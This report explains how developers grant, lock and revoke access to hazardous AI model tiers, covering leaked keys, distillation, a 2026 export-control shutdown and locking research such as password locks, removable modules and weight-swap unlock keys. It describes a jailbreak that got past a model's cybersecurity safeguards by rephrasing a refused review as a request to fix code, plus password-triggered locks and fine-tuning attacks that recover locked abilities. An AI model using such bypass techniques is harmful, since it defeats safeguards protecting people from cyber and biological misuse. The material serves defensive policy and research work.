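# Access to dangerous AI capabilities that cannot be revoked: leaked keys, shared credentials and licensing

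## What it means to grant access to a hazardous model tier

Some AI models can find and exploit flaws in software or help to design a virus. People who defend computer networks or develop medicines want those abilities, and so do criminals. Developers have therefore begun to offer such models in more than one version. The public gets one that blocks the dangerous work, and people and organisations vetted by the developer get one that permits it.

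A hazardous tier is a version or configuration of a model that has dangerous abilities and that its developer does not intend for the general public. An access grant is anything that lets a person or organisation (the holder) use a hazardous tier. Developers can withdraw some access grants within hours but can never withdraw others, so anyone who designs or judges an access scheme has to know which kind it issues.

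### Weights, credentials and unlock keys

A language model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and a computer that has the file can run a user's text through them to produce an answer. The hardware for this can be expensive. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues calculated in *Beyond Release* (2025) that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released openly, needs at least eight data-centre chips costing $200,000 or more. But a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer. Copying the file takes only storage and a connection, whatever its size.

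A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, and users send requests and receive answers without getting the weights. Every request passes through the provider, who can record it, filter it, refuse it or close the account. With open weights, anyone can download the model and run it without the provider. Solaiman and colleagues count stability among the benefits of running a model locally, because the same version keeps working with no outside dependency. For a hazardous tier that stability is a problem, because the copy also keeps working without the developer, who can no longer see what people do with it.

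Hosted models and local copies need different kinds of secret. A credential, such as a password, a passkey or an API key (a string that a program sends with its requests), gives its holder access to a hosted service. The server checks the credential before it answers. The dangerous capability stays on the server, so the provider can end the holder's access by revoking the credential.

An unlock key is a secret that switches on a hazardous tier inside a model whose weights the holder already has. Researchers have proposed several designs for openly released models with such a lock. The key works on the local copy without approval from a server, and it also works on any other copy with the same lock. If a holder publishes the key, no one can revoke it by removing it from a list of approved keys, because no such list exists.

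### Dual use, and why developers do not simply refuse everyone

A capability is dual-use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. The plainest example in cybersecurity is the exploit, code that uses a flaw in software to make the software do something its owner did not allow. A hospital may pay a tester to write an exploit to learn whether a flaw in its records system is serious enough to fix immediately, but an extortionist could use the same code to attack the hospital. AI has made exploits quick to write. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that Mythos, a restricted model from the American developer Anthropic, took 31 minutes in the company's testing to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows.

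Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. A request for help with growing it therefore looks much the same whether it comes from a vaccine maker or a poisoner. Models have begun to do some virology work too. Anthropic tested several on unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics, asking them to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that carries gene therapies into the body. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without being trained for the task. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result is far from designing a dangerous virus, but gene therapists and weapon makers would both need the skill.

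If a developer refused all such requests, defenders would lose a great deal. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reported that, according to the company, its vetted partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity with an early version of Mythos. That number overstates the protection gained so far, because a flaw remains dangerous until somebody repairs it, but attackers could have found the same flaws later with a similar model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) states that the purpose of restricted release is to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before comparable models become generally available or reach malicious actors. This argument holds only while other people lack the capability.

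Vetting users also tells the provider who is asking, which helps because the text of a request seldom reveals what the sender intends. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A filter that treats all users alike therefore has to either turn away vaccine makers or serve poisoners. But each additional person with access may misuse the hazardous tier, and their computer is one more place from which a thief may steal credentials.

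### The Fable and Mythos arrangement

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models are an example of tiered access. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a scheme for defenders of widely used software and infrastructure. An expansion in June brought the number to roughly 200, by Tolomia's count. On 9 June Anthropic launched two successors, Claude Fable 5 for general sale and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners.

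Anthropic's launch *System Card* (2026), a document of test results and safety findings, describes Fable 5 as having the same underlying weights as Mythos 5, with additional safeguards. The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one aimed at copying the model's abilities into a rival model, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was notified. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking, so they also caught harmless questions. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5 and planned a second restricted configuration for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on.

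The model that everyone can buy has the dangerous abilities, and a strong but imperfect filter blocks access to them. Anthropic ran a public contest in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on all kinds of requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such methods out. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. All of this assumes that Anthropic runs the model. A thief who copied the weights would not get the filter with them, and so would have both the public version and the restricted one.

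The arrangement then changed several times. Both models went offline in June under US export controls, and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported their return on 1 July. In August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, which cut the number of biology questions going to a weaker model by about 85%. With version 5.1 in September, it let the public use Fable to find software flaws but not to write exploits for them (Anthropic, *Made with Fable 5.1*). It initially gave only a set of US organisations access to Mythos 5.1.

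Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes a single underlying model, but organisations can now apply for the restricted version through two standing programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

| | Launch, June 2026 | Version 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public version | Fable 5 | Fable 5.2 |
| Model that answers blocked requests | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology |
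| Restricted version | Mythos 5, cybersecurity safeguards lifted | Mythos 5.2, safeguards adjusted to the holder's field and level of approval |
| Who can hold it | Project Glasswing partners | Applicants who pass vetting in cybersecurity or the life sciences |
| How holders get in | Anthropic adds partners, in consultation with the US government | Application to a verification programme |

The cybersecurity programme has levels of its own. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three:

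- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a reported flaw is real. There is no default limit on the number of users.
- Red Team Access, for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission in order to test them, allows up to 75 users.
- Specialized Access allows up to 25, for testing such things as power grids and the systems that move money between banks. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

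"Access to Mythos" can refer to several different grants. Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 mentions vetted organisations, but individuals can also apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos. Defense Access relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards and leaves the biology safeguards on.

In the most limited form of access, customers never interact with the model directly. Claude Security, for example, uses Mythos to scan a company's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest kind because a malicious user can try to steer the model, and it considers the risk much lower when customers receive only a specific output. Axios noted that OpenAI also uses tiers, reserving unrestricted use of its cybersecurity models for vetted researchers and partners.

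### One decision, and what changes after it

A developer approves a holder based on the evidence available at the time, but the grant stays in effect as the facts behind it change.

An organisation that was trustworthy when it was approved may later have new owners, or an employee with a grudge or debts. Even without such problems, the people using the model change. Under Anthropic's rules, an approved organisation can add users without a new application. At the two higher levels, new users must belong to the team named in the original application, but the organisation's own administrator admits them. The developer has therefore vetted the institution and relies on it to choose the individuals.

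The holder's security can also get worse, and it may not have been as good as the developer believed. Applicants to the programme attest that they have certain protections in place, and Anthropic will tighten its requirements for logins and keys at the Defense level on 15 December 2026. But an attestation does not stop somebody from breaking into an applicant's computers the following month and using their access, even if the applicant is loyal.

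The danger of the model itself can also rise or fall. Approval under the cybersecurity programme extends to future models, so Anthropic's judgement of an applicant today covers abilities that nobody has yet measured. These abilities can grow fast. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a score of 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for its successor, which came out ten weeks later.

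A developer's risk assessment can also change. In June Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions as very low. By September, after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 had raised the rating to low, citing greater uncertainty. But some restrictions also become unnecessary. Fable blocked searches for software flaws in June but allowed them for all customers in September.

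Revocation means making an access grant stop working after it has been issued. It is the developer's remedy for all of these changes, and it is technically simple with a hosted model. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a holder's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organisation exceeds its permitted number of users at the two higher levels, all its workspaces automatically lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

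A provider can withdraw access in response to misuse only after noticing it, so Anthropic keeps records of Mythos traffic for 30 days by default. Some customers with an existing exemption from record-keeping may keep it for Mythos 5.2 until a replacement monitoring system is ready, which leaves Anthropic with fewer records to check for misuse by those customers.

A grant of access is irrevocable if it keeps working whatever its issuer later does. This is true of a copy of the weights, and of an unlock key held by someone who has the matching model. The danger a copy poses can change after it is handed over. Solaiman and colleagues observe that people who run a model on their own machines can fine-tune it (train it further on data of their choosing) without restriction, so a holder may turn the copy into something the developer never tested.

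An issuer has to be more certain about an applicant when it cannot revoke access. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days. If it approves the wrong applicant, the harm can continue until somebody notices and closes the account. If a developer instead sends that applicant an unlock key after a two-day review, it cannot withdraw access when it notices the mistake, because there is no account to close.

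## Sorting a grant by what can be taken back

A security company with access to Mythos gets logins for its staff and API keys for its programs, and within a day of work it also has files of the model's answers. If Anthropic closes the account, the logins and keys stop working, but the company still has the files. The designer of an access scheme should therefore start by listing everything a grant provides, including whatever the holder can make with it, and ask what revocation would do to each item.

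### What revocation does to each item

A login session starts when a user signs in and the server gives their browser a temporary pass, which the browser sends with every request. The provider can usually cancel the pass within minutes, although some services accept a pass until it expires.

An API key may have no expiry date, and customers store it in programs that run unattended. The provider can switch off a key as quickly as it can end a session, but only after someone notices the misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole companies' AI keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

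Ending hosted access can also require action by more than one company. Anthropic sells its models directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and some customers use software that picks a model for them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check whether any supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model.

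Outputs are everything the model has written for the user, such as a report on a software flaw, a working exploit or advice on growing a virus. The provider can require a former holder by contract to delete them, but it cannot check that they did. An exploit becomes much less useful once people install a patch, whereas instructions for growing a pathogen keep working.

A user with enough outputs can also train another model on them. In this process, called distillation, a weaker model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The new model has its own weights and runs on the user's machines, so closing the user's account does not affect it.

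Other grants give the holder files or secrets to use on their own computers. A developer could publish an ordinary model and give vetted holders an add-on weight file, a small set of extra weights that adds the dangerous ability when loaded with the public model. Nobody can recall such a file, and its small size makes it easier to pass on than a whole model. An unlock key is even smaller and can be pasted into a message. The developer can lock its next release with a different key, but the old key still unlocks the old release. Someone with the full weights needs nothing more from the issuer, and Meta could not retrieve the weights of its LLaMA model after they leaked.

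| What the holder has | Time revocation takes | What survives | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login session | Minutes, or until the session expires | Anything the user read or saved | The provider |
| API key | Minutes, once somebody notices a problem | Outputs already received | The provider, and any cloud company or reseller in between |
| Outputs | No technical means exists | Reports, exploits, instructions | Everyone with a copy |
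| Distilled model | No technical means exists; closing accounts only hinders further collection | The new model and its training data | The developer that trained it, and anyone who has its weights |
| Add-on weight file | No technical means exists | The dangerous ability, on any copy of the matching public model | Everyone with a copy |
| Unlock key | No technical means exists for copies already released | The dangerous ability, on every copy with the same lock | Everyone who knows the key |
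| Full weights | No technical means exists | The whole model, with any changes that holders make | Everyone with a copy |

Even with hosted access, therefore, the provider can refuse future requests but cannot take back answers it has already given.

### The June 2026 shutdown

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic revoke access to two hosted models within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

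Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on relations between Europe and the United States, they gave the model code with known or deliberately planted security flaws. When Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, they asked it to fix the code instead. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the model then identified a number of flaws and in one case wrote code to demonstrate an exploit.

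At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic objected that the letter contained no specifics (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026), but that evening it disabled both models for every customer and kept its other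 models running.

Anthropic shut out Americans as well because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* points out that blocking a country would have been easier. But location doesn't reliably indicate nationality. For example, the order covered a French engineer on a temporary visa in Texas but not an American at the next desk. Business accounts made nationality even harder to check, since employees of several nationalities may use programs that share one API key.

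Mythos 5 had far fewer users, and Anthropic had vetted their organisations, but vetting an organisation does not reveal the citizenship of everyone who works there. A provider can revoke access selectively only if it knows the relevant fact about each user. If a designer expects to have to exclude people by nationality or employer, the scheme has to collect that information before granting access.

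Some early users kept the older Mythos Preview, probably because Lutnick's letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The network equipment maker Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos both confirmed to Bloomberg that they had kept access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. But these are two American companies in a group of about 200, and Anthropic did not explain how it decided who could stay. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had an invitation to join Project Glasswing before the order but later learned that it would not get access.

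Access returned in stages. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of organisations, including their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions. Anthropic no longer had to check users' nationality, only whether they belonged to an approved organisation. Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

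On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and address them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more harmless programming work.

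Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reported on 10 September that the European Commission had confirmed ENISA's access. By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had 90 minutes to respond and no technical details, Rostoum reports. The company later gave the same exploit task to other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but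 Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the Amazon paper at the company's request, also concluded that the controls harmed US cybersecurity. If they are right, the shutdown took both new models away from defenders while attackers could still get most of the same capability elsewhere.

Lawyers also disputed whether Anthropic had exported anything, and the answer depends on what a user receives. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest case of a controlled technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

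Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests the government might respond that giving users access to a model amounts to handing over the technology if they can rebuild its abilities from its answers, a process called distillation. The essay finds this argument weak because export rules do not treat giving a foreigner the runnable version of a program as a release of its source code, even though programmers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from that version. Whether or not a court would accept the comparison, AI companies have used distillation on a very large scale.

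### Outputs and distilled models

The shutdown stopped new requests, but anyone who had used Fable 5 in its first three days kept the answers. Closing every account also would not have deleted any of the thousands of flaw reports organisations had collected with Mythos Preview. A provider that cuts off a user for misuse can at least search its records for exploits the user obtained and warn the makers of the affected software.

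Distillation turns a large collection of outputs into a lasting capability. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had attributed further campaigns to seven developers. The largest, by Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Its operators gave Claude a fixed instruction in each request to write out its reasoning before the answer. Alibaba then used the transcripts to train its Qwen models.

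When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Another developer, SenseTime, bought transcripts from data vendors. The transcripts came from intermediaries that forward people's requests to Claude and keep copies, so Anthropic could not have prevented the purchase by closing a SenseTime account.

A model distilled from Claude does not come with the classifiers that protect Claude, but it may acquire dangerous abilities. Anthropic found that distillation can help a model acquire biological and cybersecurity abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. General reasoning improves performance on nearly every task, including harmful ones.

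Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so outside support for its account matters. Some came in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on the distillation of American models by Chinese developers. The advisory named six companies, five of which also appear in Anthropic's account. But a count of exchanges does not measure how much weaker the Qwen models would have been without Claude.

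Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Only one of the misuse cases it described in September involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. That case appears to be an attempt by Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, to distill Fable's cybersecurity skills. Fable's safeguards degraded the attack, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

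This is encouraging evidence for restricting a hazardous tier and putting strong classifiers on its public version, although Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detects. It also means one developer's safeguards stop protecting a capability once a comparable model is easier to copy.

Revocation cannot undo distillation, so a provider has to limit what users can collect. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. Anthropic can also require suspicious accounts to verify their identity, and it bans those that fail.

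### Dependence on whoever can revoke

A grant that can be ended within hours makes its holders dependent on whoever can end it. Rostoum argues that allied governments put themselves at Washington's mercy when they build their operations on American models. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI.

Holders can lose access through no fault of their own. ENISA lost its place because of a bypass that Amazon's researchers found in a different version of the model. According to Semafor, US officials were also worried about another recipient of Mythos, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, which they considered too closely linked to China.

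A provider can also reduce access without any government order and without telling its users. At launch, Fable 5 had a hidden restriction aimed at rival AI developers. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but affected users could mistake an altered answer for an ordinary model failure. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called it "appalling" to have his access "rug pulled" (WinBuzzer, *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible*, 2026). Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible but did not remove it (The Next Web, 2026).

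Open weights avoid all of this, because a downloaded copy keeps working whatever its developer or the US government decides. This is a strong argument for open weights when the abilities are ordinary, and a user who depends on a hosted model can keep an open one in reserve. But if a hazardous tier is released this way, a criminal's copy keeps working too. An issuer can revoke access only while the holder still needs something from it, so no scheme can end that dependence and keep access revocable.

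A second supplier offers some protection. ENISA also had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, so it would still have had a model if Anthropic alone had withdrawn access. But both companies are American. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the US government had approved, at the government's request (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026).

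Rules about who may revoke access, and on what evidence, would make the dependence easier to accept. Anthropic complied with the June order but said that the government should block unsafe models only through a transparent process set out in law. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. When asked whether Congress should concentrate on the agency's rules, Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

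Without such rules, the government may lose some of its control. Rostoum expects Chinese systems with fewer safeguards to match Fable 5 within months, and American export controls do not apply to them. If a foreign bank or ministry downloads one of these models because it fears another shutdown, neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department can revoke its access.

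## Choosing how to lock the hazardous capability

The choice of lock determines what a holder still needs from the issuer, and therefore whether the issuer can revoke the grant. A developer can make a model show the dangerous ability only when given a password, train the ability into a removable part, hide it in published weights behind an unlock key, or send encrypted weights to a machine that runs only approved software. The developer can also leave the ability out. An attacker may bypass any lock without the secret, or may obtain the secret.

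### Passwords in the prompt

The first locks for language models were passwords that the user typed into the prompt, the text sent to the model. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes several. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Another team trained models to refuse every instruction unless it came with a password. SudoLM, published in 2025, locked only chosen subjects.

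Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Lock*, designed a password for models that providers fine-tune on companies' private data. It is meant to protect a company's model if someone steals the API key. The researchers put a phrase such as "Hey! SylphicMind!" in front of 90% of the training questions and replaced the answers to the other 10% with refusals. The fine-tuned model answered only when a question came with the phrase.

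Password locks proved weak because fine-tuning a locked model on a few examples could recover the ability without the password. Someone with a leaked password does not even need to fine-tune. The developer cannot change the password without retraining the model, and if the weights are public, the old version still responds to the old password.

In *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, Khan (2025) trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to answer normally when a request comes with a key and to return a "blocked" marker otherwise. Khan also added a second barrier, code that scrambles the model's internal values just before the output step for requests without the right key. The scrambling pattern depends on a secret held by the server and changes with every request.

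Khan tested this on two models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, using separate keys for general questions, programming and mathematics. The models gave useful answers to at least 91% of prompts with the right key and at most 10% with a wrong one. But each test of answer quality used only 20 examples, and the extra code slowed the models by about 40%.

The design assumes that nobody can remove the scrambling code or read the server's secret, so it suits hosted models. Someone who had the files could delete the code, leaving only a trained password to protect the capability. For hosted models, Khan recommends that the service itself handle the keys. The provider can then cut off one user by rejecting that user's credential, without changing the key for everyone else.

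### Removable modules

When a password locks a dangerous ability, that ability is still spread through the same weights as everything else the model can do. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) try to collect it in one place during training so that the developer can detach it. They call their method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Most of them work at AE Studio, and two work at Anthropic.

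A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer contains a large block of weights called an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. With four sensitive subjects, a layer computes

output = m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + m₄E₄(x) + m₅E₅(x)

where x is the layer's input, E₁ is the core block and E₂ to E₅ are the four modules. Each m is a switch that is either 1 or 0. The core always runs, so m₁ is always 1. If E₂ is the virology module, the operator removes virology by setting m₂ to 0 in every layer, which researchers call ablating the module. This requires no retraining.

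Ablation works only if the knowledge of virology is really in E₂. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a batch of text, and the training program then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In GRAM the subject of the batch determines which weights the program adjusts:

- For a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module both run. The program always adjusts the module, but it adjusts the core only with a set probability, which was 50% in the main experiment.
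- For a batch of ordinary text, the core runs and the program always adjusts it. With a probability of 20% in the main experiment, one randomly chosen module also runs and changes, so that the model gets used to working with modules switched on.
- Modules that do not run for a batch do not change.

The 50% setting is a compromise. In trials on a small model, the separation was cleanest when sensitive batches never adjusted the core, but the model was then worse at everything. When sensitive batches always adjusted the core, the model performed better, but much more of the sensitive knowledge remained after ablation.

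The team first trained a tiny model on children's stories, with a removable module for stories about aliens. They then gave it an opening in which a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring sound outside his home. With the module on, the model wrote that Samuel found a small alien in the yard. When the team turned the module off, the model could still continue the story, but Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields instead.

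#### The test on dual-use subjects

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters. Its training text contained about 16 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web pages, scientific papers and computer code. The team added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had a module of 49.2 million parameters.

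Some subjects are harder to predict than others, so raw error rates are difficult to compare. The team therefore used a measure called the compute ratio. They trained an ordinary model on all the data and recorded its error on each subject as training went on. The compute ratio of another model is then

compute ratio = steps the ordinary model needed to reach the other model's error ÷ steps it needed to reach its own final error

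Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. If a model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did after 6,000 steps, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6. A developer wants the ratio to be near 1 for general text and permitted subjects, and as low as possible for removed subjects.

The team compared GRAM with data filtering, which removes a subject from the training data. They trained five filtered models, one without any of the four subjects and four that each kept one of them. GRAM nearly matched these models on general text, permitted subjects and removed subjects, with a fifth of the training. It reached about 0.98 on virology with the virology module on.

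The team then tried to restore the removed subjects by fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens of the missing material. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. MaxEnt, a method that tries to erase a subject after training, lost most of its effect.

GRAM's modules also work together, so an operator can switch on any combination of the four, which gives 16 versions of one model. Adapters trained afterwards did about as well as GRAM when used one at a time but generally got worse when several were active. An operator can also give partial access by setting a switch between 0 and 1, and the ability rises steadily with the setting.

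#### Missing labels and larger models

GRAM relies on labels that identify each text's subject, and nobody labels a whole training collection correctly. The team therefore trained models with 400 million parameters after removing half the labels. When a text had no label, GRAM ran and updated every module, while filtering treated the text as ordinary material. On removed subjects, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 and filtering 0.85, so GRAM removed considerably more capability. Its general performance was slightly worse, at 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering.

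Roland and colleagues think that once the labelled papers have made a module specialise in virology, unlabelled virology papers mostly change that module too. They have not confirmed this explanation. The comparison also somewhat understates how well filtering works, because a developer would normally use a classifier to look for unlabelled virology papers before training. But a classifier still misses some, and GRAM seems to be less affected by missed papers than filtering is.

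The team also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and both methods removed subjects more thoroughly from larger models. This is encouraging, but the team trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes, and even the largest is about one-eightieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A change in the training procedure also distorted GRAM's result for the permitted subject at 5 billion parameters.

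A compute ratio of 0.60 does not mean that 60% of the dangerous ability remains, because much of what a model needs to predict a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, which the core learns anyway. The ratio also does not prove that the danger is gone, because the team measured how well models predict text, not whether they can help someone grow a virus. The team also does not know whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

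Dangerous cybersecurity abilities may be especially hard to separate from useful ones. Roland and colleagues warn that there may be no method that works cleanly when the two overlap, and a model that repairs code has to recognise what is wrong with it. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to fix flawed code.

#### Where the developer keeps the module

If the module stays on the provider's server, the holder needs only a credential, and the provider can revoke access by switching the module off for that account. A jailbreak of the public version also achieves less than it would with Fable, because most of the dangerous ability should be absent when the module is off. A thief who copied everything from the server would still get all the modules.

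The developer could instead publish the weights without the module and send the module to vetted holders. The module would then be an add-on weight file, which nobody can recall after a leak.

### Unlock keys that rearrange the weights

El Feghali and colleagues, mostly at the research institute Mila and McGill University in Montreal, object to withholding parts of an open model, because outside researchers then cannot study it fully. They propose a *Tiered Language Model*, whose published file contains the whole model, including the restricted ability. The key that unlocks this ability is a list of weights to swap.

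In El Feghali and colleagues' model with 650 million parameters, the key swaps 2,742 pairs of neurons, which are small units within the MLP blocks, and five pairs of attention heads, which relate words in a text to one another. Together these make up about 5% of the parameters. The swaps change the positions of these parameters but not their values, so the model computes something different. The researchers call the arrangement without swaps the public configuration and the one with swaps the keyed configuration.

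A developer cannot add this lock to a finished model. When the team swapped 5% of the parameters of Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The model has to be trained with both configurations from the start.

#### The two training stages

In the first stage both configurations learn to predict ordinary English text. Their loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is high when the model gave the correct next token a low probability. The program uses a different loss for each group of weights:

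- Swappable 5%: L(keyed)
- Other 95%: ½ L(public) + ½ L(keyed)

L(public) and L(keyed) are the losses of the two configurations on the same text. The public configuration also uses the swappable weights, but its loss updates only the other 95% of the weights, so it comes to depend on those. The developer can then change the swappable weights later without doing much damage to the public model.

In the second stage the developer trains the keyed configuration on the restricted material. It freezes the 95% and adjusts only the swappable weights, with the loss

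L = L(private) + 0.1 × D

L(private) is the keyed configuration's loss on the restricted material. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the public configuration's predictions on ordinary text have shifted since the start of this stage. The second term penalises this shift. A weight larger than 0.1 would protect the public configuration better, but the keyed configuration would learn less.

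Training a tiered model takes little extra computation. In the first stage, the keyed configuration can take part in only one step in 20, which adds about 5% to the computation. In a comparison at 180 million parameters, the tiered model needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary one to reach the same quality on public text.

#### What the lock withstood

Models this small have no dangerous abilities worth locking, so the team used harmless substitutes. The 650-million-parameter model learned Spanish in its keyed configuration, while the public configuration did not improve. The same model also learned to follow instructions. Another AI model judged the keyed configuration's answers better than the comparison answers more than 85% of the time, against about 15% for the public configuration.

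The most precise test used 400 invented biographies and the smaller, 180-million-parameter model. Each biography gave a person's age, profession, hobby and salary. The model correctly completed every biography it was tested on when it had the key, and none without it.

The team then tested the lock against a simulated attacker who had half of the biographies but no key. They fine-tuned the public configuration on that half. The model memorised those biographies but revealed none of the others, even after 100 passes through the data.

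This attack is weaker than it may seem, because the biographies were random and knowing one person's salary does not help anyone guess another's. But skills carry over, so a model trained on some exploits gets better at writing others. Attackers defeated the prompt passwords with examples of the locked behaviour, and the same approach might bring out a hidden skill here, which the biography test does not rule out.

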